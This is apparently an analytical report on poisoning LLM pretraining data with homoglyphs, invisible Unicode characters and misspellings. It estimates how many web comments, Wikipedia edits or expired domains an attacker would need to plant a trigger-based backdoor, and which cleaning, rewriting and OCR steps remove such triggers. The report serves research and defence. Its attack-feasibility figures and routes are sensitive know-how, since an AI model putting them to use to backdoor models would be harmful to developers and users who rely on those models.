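Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, used homoglyphs to help authors find out whether a model had been trained on their work. They chose 28 substitutions for upper- and lower-case English letters, keeping only look-alikes that rendered identically in Arial and Consolas.

The method works in four steps:

1. The author picks a secret random number, called a seed.
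2. The seed determines which letters to replace, and the author applies the replacements to a whole collection of documents.
3. The author publishes only the altered version.
4. To test a model later, the author measures how well it predicts the published version and compares this with versions made from other random seeds.

A model that wasn't trained on the collection should predict the published version, made with the author's seed, about as well as versions made with other seeds. If it predicts the published version unusually well, its training data probably included the collection. Wei and colleagues express the difference as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average of the other versions. A score of −2 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and lower scores are stronger evidence.

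The study compared two ways of applying the replacements. In the global version, the seed determines whether each of the 28 substitutions is used, and that choice applies everywhere. In the word-level version, the seed determines these choices separately for each distinct word. A collection of 256 documents had about 118,000 distinct words with an average of 2.5 replaceable letters each, so the word-level version involved about 295,000 choices instead of 28.

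Look-alike characters also change how a tokenizer splits a word. GPT-2's tokenizer normally represents "have" as one token, but in one of the paper's examples the altered word takes four.

Wei and colleagues trained models with 70 million parameters on the first 100 million tokens of the Pile, showing them each document once. The word-level watermark was stronger than the global one and nearly as easy to detect as a random 20-character string added to the end of each document. This shows that a model can learn homoglyph patterns during pretraining, at least on this small scale.

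However, Wei and colleagues added the watermarks to text that the Pile's builders had already cleaned, so the experiment doesn't show that homoglyphs survive cleaning. They call it "reasonable to assume" that preprocessing will leave the random strings intact, because pretraining datasets are so large. They also acknowledge that someone could remove or manipulate either kind of watermark.

For homoglyphs, the assumption is sound for Unicode normalization but less safe for document filters. The word-level method replaces each eligible letter about half the time, so a word with two such letters has about a 3/4 chance of being altered, and a word with three has about a 7/8 chance. If most of the look-alikes are Cyrillic, a watermarked page could have a Cyrillic letter in most of its longer words. A page may start to fail an English filter at about that density, according to the rough calculation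 for fastText. A poison with a single altered word would not have this problem.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether watermarks become harder to detect in larger datasets. They kept the number of marked documents at 256 and increased the training text to up to 12 billion tokens. With random strings of 80 characters, detection weakened in the 70-million-parameter model but hardly changed in a 410-million-parameter model. They report similar findings for the word-level homoglyph watermark.

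### Fifty watermarks at once

Homoglyph watermarks interfere with each other when many authors use them. Wei and colleagues found that adding more independent homoglyph watermarks to the same training data made them harder to detect, while random-string watermarks were barely affected.

This happens because each word has only a few possible altered forms. A word with three replaceable letters has 2³ = 8 forms, including the original. If 49 other authors use the word and choose its form at random, the chance that none picks a particular form is (7/8)⁴⁹, or about 1 in 700. The model will almost certainly have seen every form of a common word, so the author's version no longer stands out.

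Li and colleagues tested the homoglyph watermark with 50 separate marks in one fine-tuning dataset. The Z-scores were mostly between −0.1 and −0.6, far too weak to count as detection. Their own invisible marks remained detectable under the same conditions.

The model had trained on all of the homoglyphs, so this failure does not mean that cleaning removed them. The statistical test failed because it could no longer distinguish one author's choices from another's. An attacker who always uses the same altered word for the same payload would face this kind of interference only if other pages contained that altered word in different contexts.

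Li and colleagues also applied several general text changes to 2,000 documents and measured how many watermarks remained detectable.

| Change to the text | Invisible marks | Homoglyph watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to lower case | 100% | 0% |
| Add random typos | 100% | 0% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 99.9% | 90.7% |
| Swap neighbouring words | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Repeat or delete tokens at random | 58.4% | 0% |

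The invisible marks sit at the ends of words, so changes to the letters usually don't affect them. Homoglyphs can remain in the text even where the result for them is zero. Converting text to lower case, for example, turns a Cyrillic capital into a small Cyrillic letter, which is still a homoglyph. This breaks the exact pattern that identifies the author, but it would not alter a trigger that consists of one lower-case Cyrillic letter.

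### Hashes in BLOOM's training data

Wei and colleagues also looked for strings that had entered a large model's training data without being planted by researchers. They chose BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, because most of its training data is public. They collected common hashes from the data's Stack Exchange pages. Hashes look like random sequences of digits and the letters a to f, and programmers often paste them into questions about code or error messages.

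One test compared how well BLOOM predicted hashes from its training data with how well it predicted random strings of the same length. Detection became reliable at about 90 occurrences in a dataset of 341 billion tokens. Some long hashes were easier to detect, including one that occurred only 12 times but had a strong score, below −10. Two other long hashes occurred many times but had weak scores because most of their occurrences were in the same document. Repetition across different documents seems to matter more than the raw count.

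The hashes show that meaningless strings can pass through a real pipeline and leave a measurable trace in a very large model. They are weak evidence that character-level poisons survive, because they contain only ordinary letters and digits, which Unicode cleaning does not change. Wei and colleagues also selected the hashes from the finished dataset, so the sample could not include any that the pipeline had removed and cannot show what share of such strings survives.

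### Models that can read invisible text

Some chatbots can read text written in tag characters, which are invisible format characters that mirror the ordinary keyboard characters. This suggests that the models' training data contained such characters, according to *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The post quotes a 2024 news report that attackers could use tag characters to hide instructions for chatbots, including Claude and Copilot.

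The inference is plausible, but it does not show that hidden messages survived cleaning. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales also use tag characters, so a model can encounter them in ordinary posts. These flags use only nine of the letters. A model that reads the whole alphabet must have worked out the other letters from the regular order of the codes or seen them elsewhere, possibly in fine-tuning text that never went through a web pipeline.

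Li and colleagues tested whether three free chatbots could repeat 130 invisible characters. They placed each character between the letters "A" and "B" and asked the chatbots to copy the text exactly. DeepSeek reproduced all 130 from both typed text and an uploaded file. Mistral's Le Chat reproduced all 130 from typed text but returned written-out codes for them when it read a file. ChatGPT reproduced 32 from typed text and 33 from a file.

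Copying is weak evidence about training data, since a model can learn to repeat tokens it has never seen before. ChatGPT's result probably reflects a filter. Unicode has 97 tag characters, and removing them from the 130 would leave 33, so the figures would fit a filter that removes tag characters and lets almost everything else through. If that is right, tag characters make up about three quarters of the set, and it is less varied than its size suggests.

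### Traces in tokenizer vocabularies

Tokenizers provide more specific evidence. Many start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pairs in a sample of text. An invisible character usually takes three or four bytes, so if a tokenizer represents it with one token, the character was probably common in that sample. The table shows how many tokens each of the 130 characters added when Li and colleagues inserted it after a letter.

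| Tokenizer | One token | Two or three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2 | 33 | 95 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 126 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 29 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 55 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 14 | 105 |

One-byte characters need no merging, but RoBERTa's results show that the set contains at most two of them. At least nine of the 11 characters in GPT-4o's first column must therefore take several bytes. Their short encodings suggest that they appeared often in the text used to build the tokenizer.

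GPT-4's tokenizer never uses four tokens for one character, even for the 95 characters that take four in RoBERTa's, so it must have learned to merge some of their bytes. It may have learned these merges from tag characters in flag emoji, although other characters can contain some of the same byte pairs.

A character that becomes one token may not have a token of its own. The small T5 model's tokenizer gives 124 of the 130 characters one token each, but probably the same "unknown" token for most of them. The model would then be able to detect those characters but not distinguish between them, so a sequence of different invisible characters could not carry a message.

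Vocabularies also preserve encoding errors. GPT-2's vocabulary contains tokens made of repeated "ÃÂ", a typical result of decoding UTF-8 text wrongly several times. Effective encoding repair would have removed most of these sequences, leaving them too rare to become tokens.

A developer can build a tokenizer from one sample of text, train the model on another, and clean the two differently. A token for the zero-width space therefore shows that the character was common in the tokenizer's sample, but not that it remained in the model's training data or that anyone had used it as a trigger.

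The evidence on homoglyphs comes from an even earlier stage. Cooper and colleagues found look-alike characters in 14 years of tweets, which shows that people regularly post altered words, often to get offensive language past moderation. Their findings do not show how many of those words remain after cleaning. A researcher could measure this by counting words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters in a raw crawl and again in the finished dataset. Separate counts would distinguish words lost with rejected pages from words changed on pages that were kept.

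## Does rewriting text with a model, or reading it from page images, erase the alterations?

Rewriting text with a language model probably erases most altered characters, because the model generates new text instead of copying the old. Reading text from page images should remove invisible characters and turn homoglyphs into the letters they resemble, but it often keeps misspellings. Both methods clean only the text they process, and model builders who rewrite pages usually also train on text they haven't rewritten.

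### How much web text do builders rewrite?

In a rewriting pipeline, the builder prompts a language model to rewrite web documents, whole or one paragraph at a time, keeping the content but improving the style, and then trains on the output. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two such prompts for Common Crawl pages, one for clear prose like Wikipedia's and the other for a question-and-answer conversation.

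*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) calls rewrites "now a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora". The share of rewrites in recent public corpora has not been established, but some rewritten datasets are large. FinePhrase, presented in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), has 486 billion tokens, equal to about 3% of FineWeb's 15 trillion. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes rewriting 83.93 billion tokens of existing text into 73.33 billion tokens of textbook and blog prose for a German model.

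Developers usually train models on rewritten text alongside the original text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.543 on tests of world knowledge after training on both raw and rewritten text, and 0.513 after training on raw text alone. The FinePhrase experiments also combined rephrased text with a second dataset.

Which pages a builder rewrites also matters. The German project rewrote only text it had judged to be of low educational value. If a builder uses the better pages unchanged, a poison in a well-written article never goes through the rewriting model.

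### What a paraphrase keeps

Graf and colleagues tested whether four kinds of poison survive rewriting. They inserted each kind into more than 250 web documents that had passed their quality filters. They split the text into pieces of at most 225 words and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each piece separately in the style of Wikipedia. Then they joined the paraphrases and checked how much of the poison was left. Three of the poisons included a trigger, a nonsense string of four letters.

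| Attack | Inserted text | Documents | What had to remain | Share that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | a question with the trigger, then 256 random code points | 257 | the trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Instruction extraction | a question with the trigger, then the same question again | 310 | an exact repetition after the trigger | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak | a harmful request with the trigger, then a harmful answer | 300 | the trigger | 6.7% |
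| Belief manipulation | a question and an answer that favours one company over another | 300 | the claim | 65.3% |

A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so it tends to keep a claim and drop a meaningless string. The harmful answer survived in 70.0% of the jailbreak documents and the trigger in only 6.7%, so at least 63.3% kept the answer but lost the trigger.

The two lowest figures understate how often the payload survived by itself, because a document that kept the garbled text or the repetition but lost the trigger counted as a failure. The form of the text can change too, and only 34.3% of the belief documents kept both the claim and the question-and-answer format.

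Some pipelines rewrite each page several times, which gives a trigger more chances to survive. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite Portuguese documents in four styles. If each version independently had a 6.7% chance of keeping a trigger, at least one of the four would keep it about 24% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that corrects a string as an error in one style will usually correct it in the others.

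All the survival rates come from one rewriting model and one prompt. Graf and colleagues also tried other triggers, which survived at similar or lower rates. Every trigger was a visible string that the researchers added to the text, rather than an ordinary word with an altered character.

### Paraphrase and back-translation

Li and colleagues did test altered characters against two kinds of rewriting, as well as against typos, synonyms and other small changes, on the same 2,000 documents. They paraphrased the text with a model called DIPPER and, separately, used the program Argos Translate to translate it into French or Russian and back into English. After either treatment, 0% of the invisible marks and 0% of the homoglyph watermarks remained detectable.

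These zeros are counts of whole marks, not single characters. A complete invisible mark contains 32 characters in eight groups of four, so a few characters could remain after the mark had become undetectable. A trigger with one zero-width space needs only that character to survive.

DIPPER was also an easy case because it is based on T5, whose tokenizer probably cannot tell most invisible characters apart, so DIPPER could not write them. GPT-4o-mini's tokenizer can represent them all, so a pipeline that rewrites text with such a model could keep some of them.

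Li and colleagues argue that paraphrasing a whole training set to remove their marks would be expensive and would degrade the data. That argument is weak for pretraining, where developers already pay to rewrite billions of tokens because doing so improves their models. In the German project, models trained only on rewritten text performed about as well as models trained on text that was originally of higher quality.

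### Would the altered "review" survive?

No published experiment has placed a zero-width or homoglyph trigger in otherwise fluent text and then rewritten it with a current language model. Most such triggers would probably disappear, because a model writes by choosing likely tokens, and the ordinary word "review" is far more likely in an English sentence than the same word broken into fragments around a Cyrillic letter. Cooper and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini, the model that Graf and colleagues used, could restore most altered tweets when told to replace look-alikes.

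However, language models can copy unusual characters, as DeepSeek did in the copying test by Li and colleagues. Whether the alterations survive therefore probably depends on the prompt. A request to tidy a page's layout leaves much more of the original wording than a request for an encyclopedia article.

Whether rewriting erases an alteration should also depend on the altered word. A good paraphrase rewords ordinary sentences but copies names, quotations and computer code. A model asked for high-quality English would normally correct "reveiw", but it may be unable to tell a misspelled surname from a rare one. Rewritten text that still contains invisible characters or homoglyphs needs the same Unicode cleaning as unrewritten text.

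### Why page images hide some alterations

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of a page into text. Dataset builders use it for PDFs, many of which are scans with no stored text. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that does this with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The tool can process a million PDF pages for about $190.

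An invisible character does not appear in the image, so the program should read the zero-width version of "review" as the ordinary word. The Cyrillic "е" looks the same as a Latin "e", and in an English word the program should output the Latin letter. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) confirms that converting text to an image and reading it back filters out invisible control sequences and near-identical look-alikes.

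OCR protects against invisible characters only if the program reads nothing but the image. Some PDFs also contain embedded text, and a tool that gives the model this text as a hint could let invisible characters back in. The OCR model could also be compromised. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a backdoored model that inserts invisible characters into its output when the image contains a certain patch. Deleting invisible characters after OCR is therefore safer than assuming there are none.

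OCR can preserve look-alikes that differ visibly from the letters they replace. In an example from *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Microsoft's model TrOCR received an image of "Mex!(0", a disguised "Mexico", and returned the same symbols. Small accents can also cause new errors. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) used a search program to find the most damaging places to add up to five accents to a short English sentence. People could still read the sentences, but with five accents TrOCR's output differed from the input by about 12 character edits on average. Once OCR has turned a word into the wrong ordinary letters, only spelling correction or rewriting could restore it.

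### Does OCR correct misspellings?

Traditional OCR programs identify characters mainly by shape, so they tend to reproduce a misspelling. Vision-language models also predict which word is likely to come next, and sometimes output the expected word instead of the printed one.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 500 English documents from C4's multilingual version, altered about 5% of the characters and turned each document into a clear page image. Fifteen systems then transcribed the images. In one version, the researchers scrambled the inner letters of 7.3% of the words, similar to changing "review" to "reveiw".

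| System | Type | Added word errors, in percentage points | Share of errors on scrambled words that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | traditional OCR | 0.17 | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general vision-language model | 0.13 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | general vision-language model | 0.97 | 1.65% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | general vision-language model | 2.29 | 27.35% |
| olmOCR-2 | vision-language model for OCR | 3.42 | 58.63% |

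An "error" here is any difference from the printed text, including a corrected misspelling. The last column is a share of the errors, not of all the scrambled words. For olmOCR-2, the newer version of the tool for training data, the two columns together give a rough upper limit on the share of scrambled words restored. Even if all the added errors fell on scrambled words, it would have misread about 47% of those words (3.42 out of 7.3) and, in doing so, restored about 27% of all the scrambled words. Roughly three quarters would have stayed misspelled, though not always in the same way.

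Lee and colleagues found that models restored words of four to six letters up to 10% of the time but never restored words of eight letters or more, so a model may correct the six-letter "reveiw". Having many misspellings on one page also causes errors in the unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B made 7.3 times as many errors on the unaltered words of scrambled pages as on clean pages.

Image compression also affects how a model reads misspellings. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) swapped two letters in 10% of the words on English pages and gave them to DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses each page into a small number of image tokens. Its precision fell by 9.9 percentage points at the strongest compression they tested and by 4.2 at the weakest. Some of these errors were corrections, as when the model read "ayreadl" as "already". With less visual detail, the model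 relies more on learned language patterns, so stronger compression may erase more misspellings while introducing other mistakes.

Telling a model to keep the original spelling does not always stop it from correcting errors. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) gave that instruction to general-purpose models reading Uruguayan documents from the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelled word "avejas" but kept "permamentes". DocTR, a traditional program, didn't appear to correct spelling, although it misread some words.

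A misspelled trigger in a set of PDFs would therefore often reach the training data, though OCR would correct some copies and misread others. To remove the rest, the builder would need a spelling corrector or a rewriting step.

### When a language model extracts web text

Language models can also replace programs like Trafilatura, which separate an article from the menus around it. This may change altered characters, depending on whether the model writes out the text itself or only selects it.

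Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, built a web dataset of 7.3 trillion tokens with a model that only selects. Their extractor works in four steps:

1. A program divides the page into blocks and makes a shortened copy of each one. It may cut a long paragraph to its first 200 characters.
2. A model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block "main" or "other". The software prevents it from writing anything else.
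3. The program takes the blocks labelled "main" from the original page, not from the shortened copy.
4. It converts them to Markdown, a simple text format.

The model never writes the article's text, so it cannot correct a misspelling or remove a zero-width space. It also processes only about 0.4% of pages, because Ma and colleagues group pages that share a template, run the model on one page from each group and turn its choices into rules for the others.

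All three versions of "review" should survive the selection. It is unclear whether the conversion to Markdown deletes any characters. If it doesn't, AICC's method would keep the zero-width spaces that Trafilatura deletes, and a builder who switched to it for better tables and formulas would lose that protection without noticing. Running Trafilatura's character test on the finished text would restore the protection.

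A model that writes out the full article would behave more like a vision-language model reading a page, and might correct some alterations while copying others. Ma and colleagues chose labels instead, partly to keep the model from inventing text. No published test compares how the two designs handle invisible characters, homoglyphs or misspellings.

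## How many web pages would have to be altered to poison a crawl?

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen web pages, and post on about 6,300 of them, to get 250 poisoned documents into a dataset built like Dolma 3. In experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. These figures come from studies of visible text. They could also hold for homoglyphs, which most pipelines leave unchanged. If the extractor deletes format characters, no realistic number of pages would be enough for a poison that relies on them.

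### How many poisoned documents does a model need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a visible trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. They designed the attack to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

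The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Earlier researchers expressed the required poison as a percentage of the dataset, which implies that larger datasets are harder to poison. If the required number is roughly constant instead, a larger crawl gives the attacker more pages to use without requiring more poison. How far this pattern extends is uncertain. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and FineWeb alone has almost 60 times as many. They also leave open whether more complex payloads need more documents.

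Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, measured poison as a share of the training data. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then turned them into chatbots. This later training had two stages: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.1%:

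- A trigger that produces gibberish still worked after both stages.
- A trigger that makes the model repeat its private instructions still worked too.
- False or biased comparisons, which need no trigger, still shifted the model's preferences.
- A trigger that makes the model answer harmful requests had no consistent effect on safety.

The gibberish attack also worked at 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens. That is roughly comparable to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

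Neither team put its poison through a cleaning pipeline. Souly and colleagues mixed theirs directly into the training data, and Yiming Zhang and colleagues inserted theirs at random positions in a sample of Dolma, which its builders had already cleaned. Zhang and colleagues argue that fluent poison would get past most filters and that a perplexity filter might catch gibberish, but they tested neither claim. The figure of 250 is therefore the number of poisoned documents that must survive cleaning, and an attacker would have to plant more than that.

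### From a web page to the dataset

Graf and colleagues estimated the losses along the way with an analysis they call HALFLIFE. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and they split the inclusion probability into three factors:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(document passes the filters)

To avoid harming real websites, the researchers simulated the attack on pages that Common Crawl had already saved. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, then extracted the text with Resiliparse and applied Dolma 3's filters.

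| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments (from a scan of 181,857 pages) | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Document passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Document then passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| Document then passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three rows multiply to 5.5%, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Document-level deduplication made no difference.

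To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). The attacker would post on only about 6,300 of them (250/(0.719 × 0.055)), because 96.6% of the pages have no comments.

These are averages, so an attacker who posted that many comments would have only about an even chance of reaching 250. If each comment survived or failed independently, a 95% chance would require about 7,000 comments.

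The filters mostly rejected pages that they would have rejected without the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned versions, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing the comments.

The real number could be higher for several reasons. The 3.4% counts all pages that display comments, but in a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 23% of such pages had a form that worked without an account. An attacker who used only those forms would have to search through about 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. Moderators and spam filters would delete some of those comments. The analysis also starts with pages already in a crawl, whereas a real attacker would need the crawler to return after the comment appeared.

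The estimate assumes that the attacker picks pages at random. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers could instead target particular websites to improve their odds, especially in languages with little text online.

### Does one comment count as one poisoned document?

Combining the two studies assumes that a page with one poisoned comment has the same effect as one of the documents Souly and colleagues used. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much text as 250 of the documents. No one has tested whether 250 comments of that length can plant a backdoor.

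Graf and colleagues trained models on poisoned text of this kind, but they measured the amount of poison in tokens rather than pages. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens. At the lowest rate they tested, 0.001%, the poison was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. The model favoured the attacker's preferred company in 63.7% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poison.

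At the measured survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get 10,000 into the dataset. Fewer might be enough, and biasing a comparison is a different task from teaching a trigger. But 260,000 is about 40 times the earlier figure of 6,300, which may therefore be far too low.

### Are the altered characters still there?

For a character-level poison, the HALFLIFE calculation needs another factor, *c*, the chance that the altered characters are intact in a document that the dataset includes. The number of pages to try then becomes

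250/(0.0013 × *c*), or about 190,000/*c*.

This extends a study of ordinary prose to a case it did not test. The table applies the formula to several situations. The value 0.067 comes from the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues, in which 6.7% of documents kept a visible trigger.

| Situation | *c* | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs or misspellings, with no step that corrects them | near 1 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
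| Any alteration that half of the included documents keep | 0.5 | 380,000 | 13,000 |
| A trigger that survives rewriting as rarely as the visible one did | 0.067 | 2.8 million | 94,000 |
| Zero-width space, with an extractor that deletes format characters | near 0 | no realistic number | no realistic number |
| Zero-width space, with Resiliparse | unknown | at least 190,000 | at least 6,300 |

When *c* is near 0, as it very probably is for zero-width spaces in FineWeb, the model may not learn a secret trigger even if the dataset includes all 250 documents.

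The last row matters most for this estimate because Graf and colleagues used Resiliparse, and how Resiliparse treats invisible characters is not established. The result for Dolma 3 could therefore be the same as for homoglyphs, or the attack could be impossible. If Resiliparse keeps the invisible characters, deleting format characters from the extracted text would bring *c* close to 0.

A builder can also lower *c* for homoglyphs with a table of look-alikes, and for misspellings with spelling correction or rewriting.

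The software that runs the comment section could also change the characters before a crawler collects the page. WordPress ran on 85.2% of the pages with comments. Graf and colleagues posted test comments to their own copy of WordPress and recovered them after extraction, but the comments contained no altered characters. Li and colleagues tested invisible characters on four websites, none of which was a WordPress site.

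The other factors would also change with the pipeline. For example, if a builder sets Trafilatura to leave out comments, the second factor falls from 71.9% to nearly zero and the attack fails whatever characters it uses. Graf and colleagues recommend this kind of defence, stricter filters for comment sections, and comparisons between successive crawls of the same page, none of which requires recognizing altered characters.

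### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

An attacker who controls the source of the text can avoid some of these losses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this.

An attacker can poison some datasets by buying expired domains. These datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If a listed domain has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different content from the same addresses. The dataset's maintainer selected and filtered only the old content, so the replacement skips those steps. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images.

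Buying a domain is less useful for poisoning text from Common Crawl, which archives the pages themselves, because the new owner cannot change pages the crawler has already saved. The new owner can still publish whole pages for later crawls to collect, without needing a comment form. Those pages still have to get through extraction, filtering and deduplication, and an extractor that deletes zero-width spaces from a comment also deletes them from an article.

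The second route uses Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of its articles for others to download. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the snapshot program reaches an article can enter the snapshot and stay there. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but conservatively estimated from records of past edits that 6.5% of such edits to English Wikipedia would enter the snapshot. At that rate, placing 250 altered articles would take about 3,800 edits, and they acknowledge that editing limits and account bans would make this harder.

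Several other language editions looked more vulnerable. The median estimate for the editions studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

Graf and colleagues object that Wikipedia is a small target, with only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. That would be a serious obstacle if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the dataset, but it matters much less if 250 documents are enough, because even a source this small contains far more. Dataset builders also tend to trust Wikipedia. Yiming Zhang and colleagues note that Dolma's builders did not apply their toxicity filter to it, and that developers often give its articles extra weight in training.

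Wikipedia may also be a better way to get invisible characters into training data. The site kept all 130 that Li and colleagues tested, and text from a snapshot doesn't have to go through a web-page extractor like Trafilatura. It is not established whether the programs that convert snapshots to plain text keep these characters.

Carlini and colleagues suggest taking snapshots in random order, or holding each one back while moderators correct it. In their data, allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits reverted from 50% to 90%. They warn that this works only if moderators recognize bad edits, which is difficult when the change is imperceptible. Moderators reading the displayed article could see a payload in plain letters but not a zero-width space.

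Common Crawl is harder to protect in this way because it has no trusted earlier version to compare a page with and no moderators who review changes.

### What has reached real crawls?

Deliberately misleading or meaningless text has already entered Common Crawl. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Yage Zhang and colleagues checked eight addresses that online communities had named as sources of generated text. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them (two crawler traps and the Poison Fountain service) and none from the other five. A page captured in early 2025 from one of the traps, Nepenthes, passed through FineWeb's whole pipeline into the released dataset.

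These counts cannot replace the 0.13% estimate because they don't include the number of pages the tools offered to crawlers, which is needed to calculate a success rate. The 564 documents are more than twice 250, but they do not share a trigger and payload, and most come from tools built to waste a crawler's time. The reported captures support only the claim that a website owner can get unwanted text into a crawl, and they provide no evidence about altered characters.

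Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison two image datasets. They found several changed images and one domain a speculator had bought to show advertisements, but no evidence of an attack. A successful character-level poison in a text dataset would be harder to spot, because there would be no changed picture to compare.

### How much does later training weaken the effect?

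Even when 250 poisoned documents survive cleaning with their characters intact, further training may weaken what the model learned from them. Souly and colleagues tested this on a 6.9-billion-parameter model they had trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. Continued training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, which cut the attack's success rate to almost zero.

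That seems to conflict with the gibberish attack of Yiming Zhang and colleagues, which survived both stages of chatbot training. The difference may lie in the training examples. The German questions directly taught the model not to produce the payload, and a developer could do this deliberately only after guessing the payload. Ordinary chatbot training does include refusals of harmful requests, which may help explain why the attack that targeted those refusals failed. Yiming Zhang and colleagues suggest that it failed because the small amount of poison did not teach the model to hold a coherent conversation.

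The evidence on poison in comments favours the developer. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much a poisoning rate of 0.1% increased the models' preference for the attacker's chosen company in experiments by Graf and colleagues.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

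The poison in this table imitated a chat transcript with speaker labels. Without the labels, as in most real comments, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning (−0.3 points). The fine-tuning data contained no poison and did not target these companies. However, 1.3 billion parameters is small for a current model, and a biased preference may fade more easily than a response to a rare trigger.

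In *PermaFrost-Attack*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who scatters small pieces of poison across inconspicuous websites. They fine-tuned six existing models on poisoned examples as a stand-in for pretraining and used no crawl or cleaning pipeline, so their results give no estimate of how many pages such an attacker would need.

The measured effect was also weak. Adding the trigger turned a refusal into a harmful answer for 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. But in three of the six models, it turned harmful answers into refusals more often than the reverse. Those models may have responded erratically to the trigger without learning the intended behaviour.

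*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether pretraining poison can survive the additional training given to agents, which are models that use software tools and take actions. According to the paper, earlier studies of pretraining poison looked only at the text that chatbots produce.

### What stands in the attacker's way?

The attacker gets almost no feedback. A comment posted today might enter a dataset months later, and a company might train on that dataset later still, without publishing its sources. Until the finished model is available, the attacker cannot tell whether the poison failed because a moderator deleted it, a filter rejected the page or a program removed the characters.

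Attackers can run the public pipelines themselves, but this may not help them much. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds using the results from Dolma 3's filters, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. That makes sense if the rest of the page largely determines whether the document passes.

An attacker could learn more about which characters survive by testing against a public pipeline, for example whether an extractor deletes a zero-width space. The attacker would still have to guess whether a private company uses the same extractor. If the guess is wrong, a single deletion rule can remove the trigger from every document. Homoglyphs and misspellings carry less of this risk because fewer pipelines change them.

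Despite these difficulties, the numbers required are small. Graf and colleagues consider attempts on 100,000 to 1 million pages feasible with automated commenting. Even if the attacker needed 260,000 comments, 40 times the simplest estimate, automated software could post them, though website owners would have many more chances to notice.

The number of pages required is therefore unlikely to stop an attack that uses homoglyphs or misspellings. Such an attack might still fail because short comments may not teach a model the trigger, or because later training may erase it. A single line of code in the extractor can stop an attack that uses format characters before training begins, however many pages the attacker alters.

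## Are curated fine-tuning datasets easier to poison this way?

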